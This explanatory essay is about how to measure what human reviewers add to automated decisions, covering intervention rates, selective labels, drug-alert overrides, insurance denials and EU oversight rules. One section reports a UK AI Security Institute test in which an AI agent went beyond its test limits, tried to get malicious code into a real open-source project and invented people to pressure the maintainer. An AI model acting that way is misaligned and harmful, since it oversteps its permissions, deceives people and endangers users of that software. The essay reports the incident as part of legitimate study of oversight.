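# Measuring what human reviewers add to automated decisions

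## What a human reviewer adds, and why it is hard to observe

Human review of automated decisions means giving a person the power to accept, change or stop a machine's decision before or while it takes effect. Judges do this when they receive a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Child-welfare workers do it when they see a computer-generated score beside each call about possible neglect. Safety drivers are trained to sit in self-driving test cars and can take over at any time. The newest reviewers supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

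Human reviewers cost money, so whoever pays them has reason to ask what they add. The amount of review a system needs is fairly easy to measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems that differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. The benefit of review is difficult to measure because it depends on how much worse the results would have been without it.

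### The four results of a review

Here, a reviewer is any person who can accept, change or stop a machine's decision before or while it takes effect. In an override, the reviewer replaces that decision with another. For a vehicle or an AI agent, this is usually called an intervention. The intervention rate is the share of decisions in which the reviewer steps in, or the number of times the reviewer does so per mile or per hour. It is called the override rate when decisions are made case by case, as with bail or benefit claims.

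Take a firm whose software clears 10,000 payments, of which it should have stopped 100. A reviewer looks at all of them and stops 150. Sixty of those were fraudulent and 90 were perfectly sound. The machine can be right or wrong and the reviewer can accept or override, which makes four possible results:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Correct decision stands: 9,810 | Mistaken override: 90 |
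| Machine wrong | Missed error: 40 | Caught error: 60 |

A missed error is a machine error that the reviewer accepts, and a mistaken override is an override of a decision that was right. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. (Where a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, and that does not count as a catch.)

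The override rate in this example is 1.5%. The software alone got 9,900 payments right, an accuracy of 99.0%. The reviewer corrected 60 errors but introduced 90, leaving 9,870 payments right. Her review therefore made the decisions worse as measured by accuracy, which fell to 98.7%.

### What the review is worth

Accuracy weights every error equally. Suppose instead that a fraudulent payment costs the firm 50 units and a sound payment delayed for a day costs it 1. With the software alone, the firm would have lost 5,000 units on 100 frauds. With the reviewer, it loses 2,000 on the 40 frauds she missed and 90 on the sound payments she wrongly stopped, for a total of 2,090. The review saves 2,910 units, before subtracting its own cost.

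That saving, less the cost of the review, is the reviewer's marginal contribution: the expected loss with the machine alone, minus the expected loss with machine and reviewer, minus what the review costs. In words, it equals the machine's error rate times the catch rate times the severity of the errors caught, minus the harm of mistaken overrides, minus the cost of review. Per decision,

V = e × k × S − (1 − e) × m × H − c

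where e is the machine's error rate, k the catch rate, S the average severity of the errors that the reviewer catches, m the share of correct machine decisions that she overrides, H the average harm of a mistaken override, and c the cost of reviewing one decision. For the payments, the first term is 0.01 × 0.6 × 50, or 0.30 units, and the second is 0.009. The firm gains as long as a review costs less than 0.291 units per payment.

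S is the average severity of the errors the reviewer catches, not of all the errors the machine makes. Severity is the harm an error causes if nobody corrects it. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors may be catching only those that hardly matter, or may be catching the rare severe ones that cause most of the harm.

A published rule built from nearly the same parts leads to the opposite conclusion about these payments. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads fields off financial documents, assigns the same loss L to an error in a field whether the machine made it or it remains after review. If the machine is right with probability q, a reviewed field is still wrong with probability r, and a review costs c, then review has the lower expected loss only when q < 1 − r − c/L. For these payments, q is 0.99 and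 r is 0.013, so the right-hand side can never exceed 0.987, and review would not lower the expected loss even if the reviewer worked for nothing. The two results differ entirely because the rule uses the same L for a delayed payment as for a fraudulent one. The paper does mention that a practical model may need to account for errors introduced during review.

The ratio between the two harms can therefore decide whether review is worthwhile. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines a case in which the overseer is a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to a person. Giving the overseer a detailed record of how an answer was produced cut its missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised its false alarms, the counterpart of mistaken overrides, from 39% to 60%. Over 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the change avoids 7 missed errors and adds 105 false alarms, so it breaks even only if a missed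 error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. The payment reviewer's 60 catches outweigh her 90 mistaken overrides, not counting her pay, if a fraud does more than one and a half times as much harm as a delay.

### What the records leave out

The calculation above assumed that all four counts in the table were known. A real firm's log gives only two totals, 9,850 acceptances and 150 overrides, but the formula requires the number of errors and sound payments within each. Even if the firm knew that its software had made exactly 100 errors, the log would be consistent with a reviewer who caught all of them and also stopped 50 sound payments, a gain of 4,950 units, or with one who caught none and stopped 150 sound payments, a loss of 150 units.

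Errors that reviewers miss stay hidden because few organisations recheck decisions that a reviewer has accepted. A full recheck takes about as much work as the first review, so some organisations check a sample instead. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling happens after the decision has taken effect and may leave errors outside the sample undiscovered.

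Not knowing the missed errors does less damage to the calculation than one might expect. An accepted decision turns out the same whether or not the reviewer was there, so it drops out of the comparison with the machine alone. The firm needs the missed errors to work out the catch rate, and so to judge whether a more careful reviewer would be worth more. For the marginal contribution of the reviewer it already has, it could in principle look only at the 150 overrides, sort the catches from the mistakes, and put a cost on each. (This assumes that the machine itself would be no different without her. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing when they expect people to catch the errors, and in that case some of the errors she catches are there because she is.)

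Judging an override requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same case if the reviewer had not stepped in. Sometimes this is easy to establish. For example, anyone can check whether software misread the total on an invoice by looking at the invoice. But in many of the settings where review matters most, the override prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened. If a safety driver brakes and there is no collision, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped on its own.

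For decisions about people, this difficulty is called the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) illustrate it with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases him. The available outcomes, or labels, therefore depend on earlier human decisions and are far from a random sample.

Because of selective labels, court records can expose a judge's mistakes when she overrides the machine to release a defendant, but almost none of her mistakes when she overrides it to detain one. If the machine recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, the court can see whether the defendant appears. If the machine recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, she has either prevented a missed court date or jailed someone who would have turned up, and the court cannot observe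 which.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same asymmetry when, as a graduate student, he advised a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, repayment data showed who was right. When the officer had refused an application that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment data. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes a version of this problem in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only in cases that staff screened in for investigation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive, especially where a decision screens people in or out.

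Estimating how a detained defendant would have behaved from released defendants with the same age, charge and record can mislead, because the judge may have seen something that the recorded data do not contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out this problem. If the defendant threatened a witness in the corridor, he is not like the people who match him on paper, and their good behaviour is no evidence that detaining him was an error. The comparison would be fair if the judge merely disliked his manner, but the file looks the same either way. Statisticians can partly solve this problem, but they need either luck in how cases reached reviewers or a deliberate experiment.

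### Machine alone and person alone

A reviewer's marginal contribution is the difference in performance between the machine and reviewer together and the machine alone. Evaluations of whether the human in the loop helps often compare the pair with the person alone instead, which measures what the machine adds.

Suppose the firm's staff, working without any software, would have got 300 of the 10,000 payments wrong. Software and reviewer together get 130 wrong, so the vendor can truthfully say that its product cuts errors by more than half. That comparison helps the firm decide whether to buy the software. Whether to keep the reviewer depends on a comparison with the software alone, which got only 100 wrong. A good result on either comparison implies nothing about the other.

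Even a reviewer who would do worse than the machine alone may have something to add. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which the EDPS quotes at length, that employers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task". Her argument is strongest when the reviewer has the same information as the machine but less skill. It is weaker when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, because the two then make errors on different cases, and the reviewer can be right about some cases the machine gets wrong even if she is worse on average.

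It is easier to get evidence on how people using the software compare with people deciding alone than on how they compare with the machine deciding alone. D'Amour explains why in commenting on a statistical framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues. An agency can randomly assign cases to officers with or without the software, let both groups make real decisions, and compare them. Under the framework's assumptions, this gives a definite number for the difference in how well the two groups classify cases, even though some outcomes stay hidden. But in fields where nobody yet trusts the machine to decide, it only makes recommendations, and their consequences are visible only where a live decision-maker happened to choose the same thing. The comparison with the machine alone therefore gives only a range. With one live system to compare against, the range widens as the share of cases that the person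 refused and the machine would have approved increases. Where the person is reviewing that same machine, those cases are her overrides in the harsh direction, which the court records could not sort either.

### Oversight as a legal requirement

Legislators have meanwhile required human oversight. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text as consolidated at 27 July 2026, requires that high-risk AI systems be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and halt it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. The article does not specify a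 catch rate or how to establish that the oversight was effective.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI in products covered by existing EU product legislation, the duties start on 2 August 2028. High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in service before those dates have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

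Such rules rest on the assumption that people can correct machines. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including the draft AI Act, and found this assumption largely untested. Twenty of the documents restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining the word precisely. None of the 41 required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using them.

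Green then reviewed the research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that most of it counts against the policies. People defer to wrong recommendations. London police officers judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also override correct recommendations. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often rejected advice to release people, which increased detention. Green notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. He also objects that a nominal overseer makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt and gives its owners someone to blame.

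This is strong evidence against assuming that a reviewer adds value, but weaker evidence that reviewers add none. Green writes that people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm are "typically incorrect", which describes how often they are wrong, not how much their errors matter. Ninety of the payment reviewer's 150 overrides were also incorrect, yet she saved the firm 2,910 units. Showing that a reviewer does harm would require measuring the effects of the overrides as well as counting them. Green's remedy does not depend on whether reviewers do harm. He would require an agency to show by experiment, before adoption, that people can perform the oversight it proposes and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The second requirement uses the person-alone baseline, so an agency could meet it with a reviewer who makes the algorithm's results worse.

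The EDPS reached a similar conclusion three years later. It defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which is close to requiring a positive marginal contribution before costs. One assumption it rejects is that combining human and machine automatically works better. Its case studies include Poland's employment service, where advisers could in theory override a program that sorted job seekers into categories. But the advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and managers in some offices discouraged or forbade overrides.

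Regulators still use the override rate to judge whether a human review is real. Green found guidance from European and British data protection bodies under which a decision should count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. It says the figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about whether the officers were judging for themselves. A 95% agreement rate is consistent with both readings, and also with officers stepping in only for the few women whose risk the system had most dangerously misjudged.

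## Why a low intervention rate can go with a high value

Police officers who follow a system's recommendation in 95% of cases override it in the other 5%. Some of those overrides catch errors and others are mistakes, and the intervention rate adds the two together. In the symbols used for the payments,

r = e × k + (1 − e) × m

where r is the intervention rate, e the error rate, k the catch rate and m the rate of mistaken overrides. For the payments, catches contribute 0.6 percentage points and mistaken overrides 0.9, which makes the 1.5% in the log.

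Someone who knows only r has one equation with three unknowns. An intervention rate of 0.1% could come from a machine that errs once in a thousand decisions and a reviewer who catches every error. It could also come from a machine that errs once in ten decisions and a reviewer who catches 1% of the errors, or from a perfect machine and a reviewer who mistakenly overrules it once in a thousand decisions. Learning e from the machine's test results would still leave k and m unknown. Even knowing all three would not be enough to calculate the value of the review, because the equation does not include severity.

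The intervention rate does limit the value of review. A reviewer catches at most one error per intervention, so review is worth at most r × S − c per decision, where r is the intervention rate, S is the average severity of the errors she catches, and c is the cost of a review. If she intervenes once in a thousand decisions and each review costs $1, her interventions must save at least $1,000 on average for review to cover its cost.

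### Two firms with the same log

Suppose two firms use software to approve invoices from suppliers. In each firm, the software makes 100,000 decisions a year. A reviewer checks every decision, at a cost of $1 each, and intervenes 100 times. Suppose also that all the interventions are correct. In the first firm, each one stops a $20 overcharge. In the second, 99 do the same and one stops a $5 million transfer to a fraudster.

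| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Saved on overcharges | $2,000 | $1,980 |
| Saved on the large transfer | $0 | $5,000,000 |
| Cost of review | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Net result | −$98,000 | +$4,901,980 |

The typical intervention in both firms corrects a $20 overcharge. The second firm's interventions save about $50,000 on average, but nearly all of the savings come from one case. An auditor who checks ten of that firm's interventions at random has a 90% chance of finding only $20 overcharges and concluding that the review wastes money.

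These could also be the same firm in different years. Suppose a fraudulent transfer of that size gets past the software once in 100,000 decisions on average, and the reviewer catches every one. In a year of 100,000 decisions, the chance of no such transfer is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, and of two or more 26%. The review is worth about $49 a decision in the long run, but in more than a third of years the firm's accounts would show a loss of about $98,000.

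### What a clean record rules out

In that firm, the chance of two years in a row without an event is 14%, and of three years 5%. The 5% figure is the basis of what statisticians call the rule of three. Under this rule, if an event has not happened in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. At a rate of q per case, the chance of seeing no event in n cases is (1 − q) to the power of n, which drops to 5% when q × n reaches about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, the event would probably have happened at least once.

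The first firm's log contains no severe catch in 100,000 decisions, but the true rate could still be as high as three per 100,000. At $5 million each, those catches would be worth $150 a decision. The log is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 98 cents a decision to a gain of about $149. To bring the upper limit down to the $1 that a review costs, the firm would need 15 million decisions without a severe catch, which would take 150 years at its present volume. In general it takes about 3 × S/c decisions, where S is now the cost of the severe error and c the cost of a review, so the more costly the error, the longer the record must be before the absence of catches counts as evidence.

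One severe error caught is more informative than none. One such catch in 100,000 decisions gives a 95% interval for the rate of about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. That makes the review worth between $1.27 and $279 a decision, so even the low end covers its cost. But this holds only if the firm chose the period before knowing what would happen in it. The interval is invalid if the firm started counting because of the catch, or if a journalist picked this firm out of a hundred because of it.

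The calculations also assume that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, but software tends to violate both assumptions. One fault can cause many errors in a single afternoon, and 100,000 decisions then provide far fewer than 100,000 independent chances to detect it. Each update may also change the error rate, so last year's clean record may not apply to the current version.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

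Self-driving cars are an extreme example. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles they would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Its benchmark for deaths is the American rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (by the rule of three again, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

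That is the best case, since a real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than people, if they are, researchers would need more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. The distances are manageable for more frequent events. With no failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

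Ten years later, the fleets have grown and the pattern they described has held. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Waymo's safety page reports that in 220.6 million driverless miles to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had on comparable streets. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because the mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) puts the total at 271.3 million miles by the end of June, which was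 still too few for such a result.

A frequent outcome can be a misleading measure of a rare one. Waymo explains that it always includes deaths when it counts serious injuries, because a technology that often killed people but seldom injured them would otherwise look much safer than it was. Similarly, a reviewer who spots nine overcharges out of ten may still approve the $5 million transfer, because a fraudster has worked to make it look normal. Her catch rate on common errors is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to her catch rate on severe ones unless the two kinds of error look alike to her.

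Kalra and Paddock were asking about the car's safety. Measuring what a safety driver adds is harder, because it requires comparing the death rate with her to the death rate without her. Suppose the car alone would cause deaths at the same rate as human drivers, and the safety driver prevents half of them. By the formula that gave the 11 billion miles, demonstrating her effect would take about 1.1 billion miles, and more if researchers didn't already know the car's own rate exactly. Waymo's driverless miles come close to measuring a machine alone, although its cars can request information from remote staff in difficult situations. But those miles cover only the versions that the company considered good enough to release.

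A reviewer's value becomes harder to measure as the machine improves. Kalra and Paddock point out that better self-driving cars are harder to assess because they fail so rarely. Similarly, a reviewer intervenes less often when the machine is better, so each year's log contains fewer cases that could show whether the remaining interventions matter.

### One rejected contribution

The $5 million transfer is hypothetical. A somewhat similar real case occurred in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that examines advanced AI models for risks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a security exercise on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

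Most runs went as planned, but in ten runs AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The reviewer was the project's maintainer, who decides which of the changes proposed by the public to accept. The agent invented people to pressure him to approve the code, and he refused.

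The direct counterfactual is unusually clear here, because the code would have gone in if he had approved the change. The case shows that an agent can make a severe error of this kind without being asked to, and that a human can stop one. It is also better evidence than most anecdotes, because AISI went back through all 122 runs instead of publishing only the attempt that failed.

This single catch leaves the quantities in the value formula almost as uncertain as before. The reviewer caught the one attempt he was shown, a catch rate of 100%, but a reviewer who catches only one such attempt in twenty would have had a 5% chance of doing the same. The frequency is also uncertain, because AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and its own test conditions helped to cause it. The severity is unknown too, since it depends on how many people would have installed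 the code and how soon one of them would have noticed. Unusual network traffic alerted AISI's security staff, who ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and this might have limited the damage even if the reviewer had given his approval.

The credit is also hard to assign. AISI mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and tested it in isolation. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, identifies him as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He warned the maintainer, though the invented users' replies made him doubt his finding for a while. If the maintainer would have approved the change without that warning, letting an outsider read the code and object was very valuable, and the maintainer's review alone added nothing here. AISI judges that in several cases the margin was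 narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

### When the reviewer approves everything

A reviewer who approves everything without reading it also has a low intervention rate. If she objects to a hundred decisions at random to look busy, her rate is the same as in the two firms above. Her employer can still argue, as this section does, that she may one day prevent a disaster even though nothing has happened so far, and he could not be proved wrong from a log of ordinary length. Because this argument can be made equally well for useful and useless checks, it is not evidence that a check is useful.

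The argument becomes testable once its defender states it in numbers. He is claiming that the frequency of severe errors, times the share that the reviewer catches, times their cost, exceeds the cost of review. With errors of $5 million and reviews at $1, and leaving aside small errors and mistaken overrides, the product of the first two has to be at least one in 5 million:

| Severe errors by the machine | Catch rate at which review pays for itself |
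|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 decisions | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 20% |
| 1 in 5 million | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | Even a perfect reviewer costs more than she saves |

The top row shows why the disaster argument is so persuasive. If severe errors are that frequent, even a very poor reviewer is worth employing. At the frequency in the bottom row, no amount of diligence would make a reviewer worth employing.

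The catch rate is the easiest of these quantities to test, because the employer can plant known severe errors among the real cases instead of waiting for the machine to fail. If he plants 60 and she approves them all, the upper limit on her catch rate is 3/60, or 5%, by the rule of three. Review at $1 could then pay for itself only if severe errors occurred more than once in 250,000 decisions. A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, since catch rates tend to fall when errors are rare and a test with many planted errors may overstate hers.

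Frequency and cost have to come from somewhere other than the reviewer's log. The employer can run the software on old cases whose right answers he knows, or pool records with other firms that use it. For cars, Kalra and Paddock suggest simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and accelerated testing, while warning that uncertainty will remain even so. Losses help as well. A missing $5 million usually comes to light, so across an industry one can set the severe errors that reviewers caught beside those that went through. Eight catches and two losses would suggest a catch rate of 80%. Ten losses and no catches would suggest that the reviewers were approving everything. (This works poorly where missed errors stay hidden, as with malicious code that nobody discovers.)

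Sometimes nobody can estimate how often serious errors get past the software, and this may be true of AISI's agents. The employer can then calculate how frequent those errors must be for review to be worth its cost. If reviewers caught 90% of errors in testing and review costs $1 per decision, it pays when a $5 million error gets past the software more than once in 4.5 million decisions. The employer and his critics may still disagree about whether errors are that frequent, but that is a question of fact. If reviewers caught almost no errors in testing, review adds little value however frequent the errors are.

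Reviewers can also cause rare disasters. The example of the two firms assumed that every intervention was right, but a reviewer might block a payment on which a large contract depends, or swerve into a cyclist the car had detected. After 100,000 decisions without a severe mistaken override, the same 3/n applies, so a harm of up to $150 a decision remains possible. An estimate of a reviewer's value that includes the disasters she might prevent must also include those she might cause, with evidence on how likely each is.

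Even where the argument holds, it may justify less review than its defender wants. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 invoices are large enough to lose $5 million, reviewing those costs $1,000 and keeps the whole $5 million benefit. The other 99,000 reviews can catch only $20 overcharges, and the savings don't cover the cost of reviewing. Review should also be compared with other safeguards. After its incident, AISI began building finer controls on what its agents can reach on the internet, and monitoring that can block an action during a test, rather than relying on maintainers to be more vigilant.

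### Value that no count of interventions includes

An intervention may also prevent errors in later cases, if somebody finds out why the machine was wrong and fixes it. Kalra and Paddock say that developers use test-driving to improve their cars as well as to evaluate them, and can analyse a driver's takeover afterwards to work out what the car would have done. Replays of test drives suggest that few takeovers prevent a collision, but one that doesn't may still expose a fault that would have caused a collision elsewhere.

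The value of fixing an error at its source can be large compared with the direct saving from catching it. An error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions appears about ten times a year in the first firm's log, and catching it saves the firm $200 a year. Suppose a vendor runs the same software for a hundred firms of that size. If the first firm reports the error and the vendor fixes it, the fix prevents about 1,000 errors a year, worth $20,000. Five such fixes would be worth more than the $98,000 the first firm loses on its review, though nearly all the benefit would go to other firms.

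The vendor can measure part of this by running the old version and the repaired one on the same invoices and counting the difference. It is harder to know how much of the improvement to credit to the reviewer. A supplier's complaint might have led to the same repair a month later, in which case her catch prevented only one month of errors. A smaller review might also have been enough. An error that occurs ten times a year has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in a random fifth of the invoices, which costs $20,000 to review instead of $100,000. Learning from corrections is therefore a good reason to review some decisions, but a weak reason to review all of them.

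AISI's changes after its incident are also indirect value. Besides the network controls and monitoring, it is adding checks to confirm that test tasks can be solved as intended, and searching earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. But an automatic alert about network traffic, not the maintainer's refusal, started its investigation, so counting these improvements as a return on human review would require showing that they would not have happened without it.

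Review can also change behaviour before any case reaches the reviewer. A clerk who knows that someone will read the file may prepare it more carefully, and a fraudster may choose a firm that doesn't review cases. These effects aren't recorded as interventions, and strong ones lower the intervention rate because fewer errors are left to catch. Expecting a review can instead make people less careful, as in the EDPS's warning about neglected testing.

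An employer could estimate how expecting a review affects clerks' work by telling a randomly chosen half of them that a reviewer will read their files, then checking the work of both halves to the same standard. There is usually no such comparison for the people who build the machine. They build one version, knowing that somebody will check its decisions, so nobody can observe how carefully they would have worked without that check.

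## Override and approval records from deployed systems

An organisation that has never tested its reviewers usually still has a log of what they did. A typical entry records the machine's output, the final decision, the reviewer's name, how long the reviewer had the case open and, if the software asks for one, the reason for disagreeing. It doesn't show whether the machine or the reviewer was right. Judges who depart from risk scores leave similar records, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found high override rates but little evidence on when the overrides improve decisions.

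A low intervention rate can mean that the system rarely makes mistakes, that the reviewer has stopped checking, or that the reviewer intervenes only when it matters. A high rate is just as ambiguous. Records from hospitals, a health insurer and several software companies show how well one can tell these explanations apart.

### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show a warning, for example that the patient is allergic to the drug or that the dose is too high for her kidneys. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning. The warning is the automated decision, and dismissing it is an override. The override rate is therefore the share of warnings that doctors dismiss, and it does not include dangerous orders that triggered no warning.

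*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of such warnings, in which doctors dismissed between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. Later counts are near the top of that range or above it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a hospital in Medina dismissed 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports a dismissal rate of 98.9% for 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023.

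A rate of 98.9% could mean that doctors no longer read the warnings. It could also mean that nearly all the warnings were wrong, in which case the doctors were right to dismiss them. To find out, researchers in many of the studies had pharmacists or doctors take a set of dismissed warnings, read the patients' charts and judge each dismissal against criteria based on guidelines and earlier research. If the patient had already taken the drug without trouble, for instance, the dismissal could count as appropriate. Experts within a study mostly agreed with each other. (Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97.)

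The share of dismissals that the experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was fairly high for allergy warnings, at 63.4% or more in every study that measured it. For warnings about drug interactions it ranged from 0% to 95%, and the override rate was a poor guide to where in that range a hospital would fall. Four of the studies that Poly and colleagues list show this:

| Setting | Interaction warnings that doctors dismissed | Dismissals that experts judged appropriate |
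|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, June to November 2016 | about 87% | 0% |
| Intensive care, July 2016 to April 2017 | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Outpatient practices, 2009 to 2011 | 60.2% | 12.0% |
| Teaching hospital, 2009 to 2012 | 68.2% | 62.0% |

The two intensive care studies would look almost the same in an override log, but doctors were usually right to dismiss the warnings in one study and never right in the other. Some of the gap may come from how the experts judged the overrides, since the studies did not use the same criteria. A high kappa only shows that the experts within one study agreed with each other. Poly and colleagues list no criteria for the study that found 0% of overrides appropriate.

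When most dismissals are appropriate, a high override rate mainly measures how poor the warnings are. Poly and colleagues conclude that hospitals should first revise the warnings about allergies and duplicate drugs, because large proportions of those dismissals were appropriate. Poor warnings can also tire reviewers. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* describes how false warnings can make dismissal a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the few warnings that could have prevented harm.

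Doctors can be less likely to dismiss warnings aimed at fewer patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Doctors dismissed 37% of the warnings, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. The rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

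Rheumatologists may dismiss more warnings than emergency doctors because they see more patients who already take these painkillers, not because emergency doctors are more careful. Doctors dismissed 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such painkillers before. Subtracting those warnings from the totals leaves 949 for everyone else, of which doctors dismissed 37, or 4%. Doctors also dismissed fewer warnings for patients with the slowest metabolism (30%) than for those with intermediate metabolism (39%). We would expect both patterns if doctors read the warnings and follow them more often when the danger seems greatest, but nobody in this study judged whether the dismissals were right.

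Kidney warnings are a less favourable case. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors dismissed 78.2% of 4,120 warnings over three years. Experts read the charts for 289 of these dismissals and judged 204 to be mistaken. They considered the other 85 appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped for a short time.

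Doctors who received more kidney warnings dismissed a larger share of them, which gives some support to fatigue as an explanation. Forty of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the warnings and dismissed 90.5% of them, while the rest, who had received 20 or fewer each, dismissed 70% on average. But the doctors who dismissed warnings most often were only slightly less likely to be right when they did so. If fatigue had impaired their judgment, the gap should have been larger. Doctors who rarely saw these warnings seem to have misjudged them too, though 289 dismissals by 35 doctors are too few to be sure.

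The reasons that doctors select from a menu are hard to interpret. In Medina, the most common was "will monitor as recommended", at 33% of overrides, followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended", at 27.1%. When a doctor adjusts the dose as the warning recommends, the log still records an override. If doctors meant what they selected, about 60% of these overrides were partial acceptances. But they may have clicked whichever option would close the window fastest. The hospital could find out by checking whether the blood tests and dose changes took place.

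Few of these studies followed patients to see whether dismissing a warning led to harm; Poly and colleagues found five. In one, from intensive care, 16.5 adverse drug events followed every 100 dismissals that experts judged inappropriate, compared with 2.74 for every 100 they judged appropriate. This suggests that the experts' judgments had some validity, although at least five in six of the dismissals they considered inappropriate led to no recorded harm. The patients in the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how ill they were, so heeding the warnings might not have prevented all the additional adverse events.

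### Claims that doctors sign in seconds

Doctors who dismiss nine in ten warnings leave evidence that they disagreed with the software, whereas doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed denials in bulk. Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags the claim if the two do not match on Cigna's list. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims go to one of Cigna's medical directors.

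ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum, a news service, examined internal Cigna records. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that pace.

That average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't quite prove that nobody reviewed anything. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. If the doctors had spent 0.2 seconds on nearly every claim and an extra five minutes on one in 300, the average would still have been 1.2 seconds, and they would have read 1,000 files with some care. This might have been a sensible use of their time if they had picked the files that most needed review.

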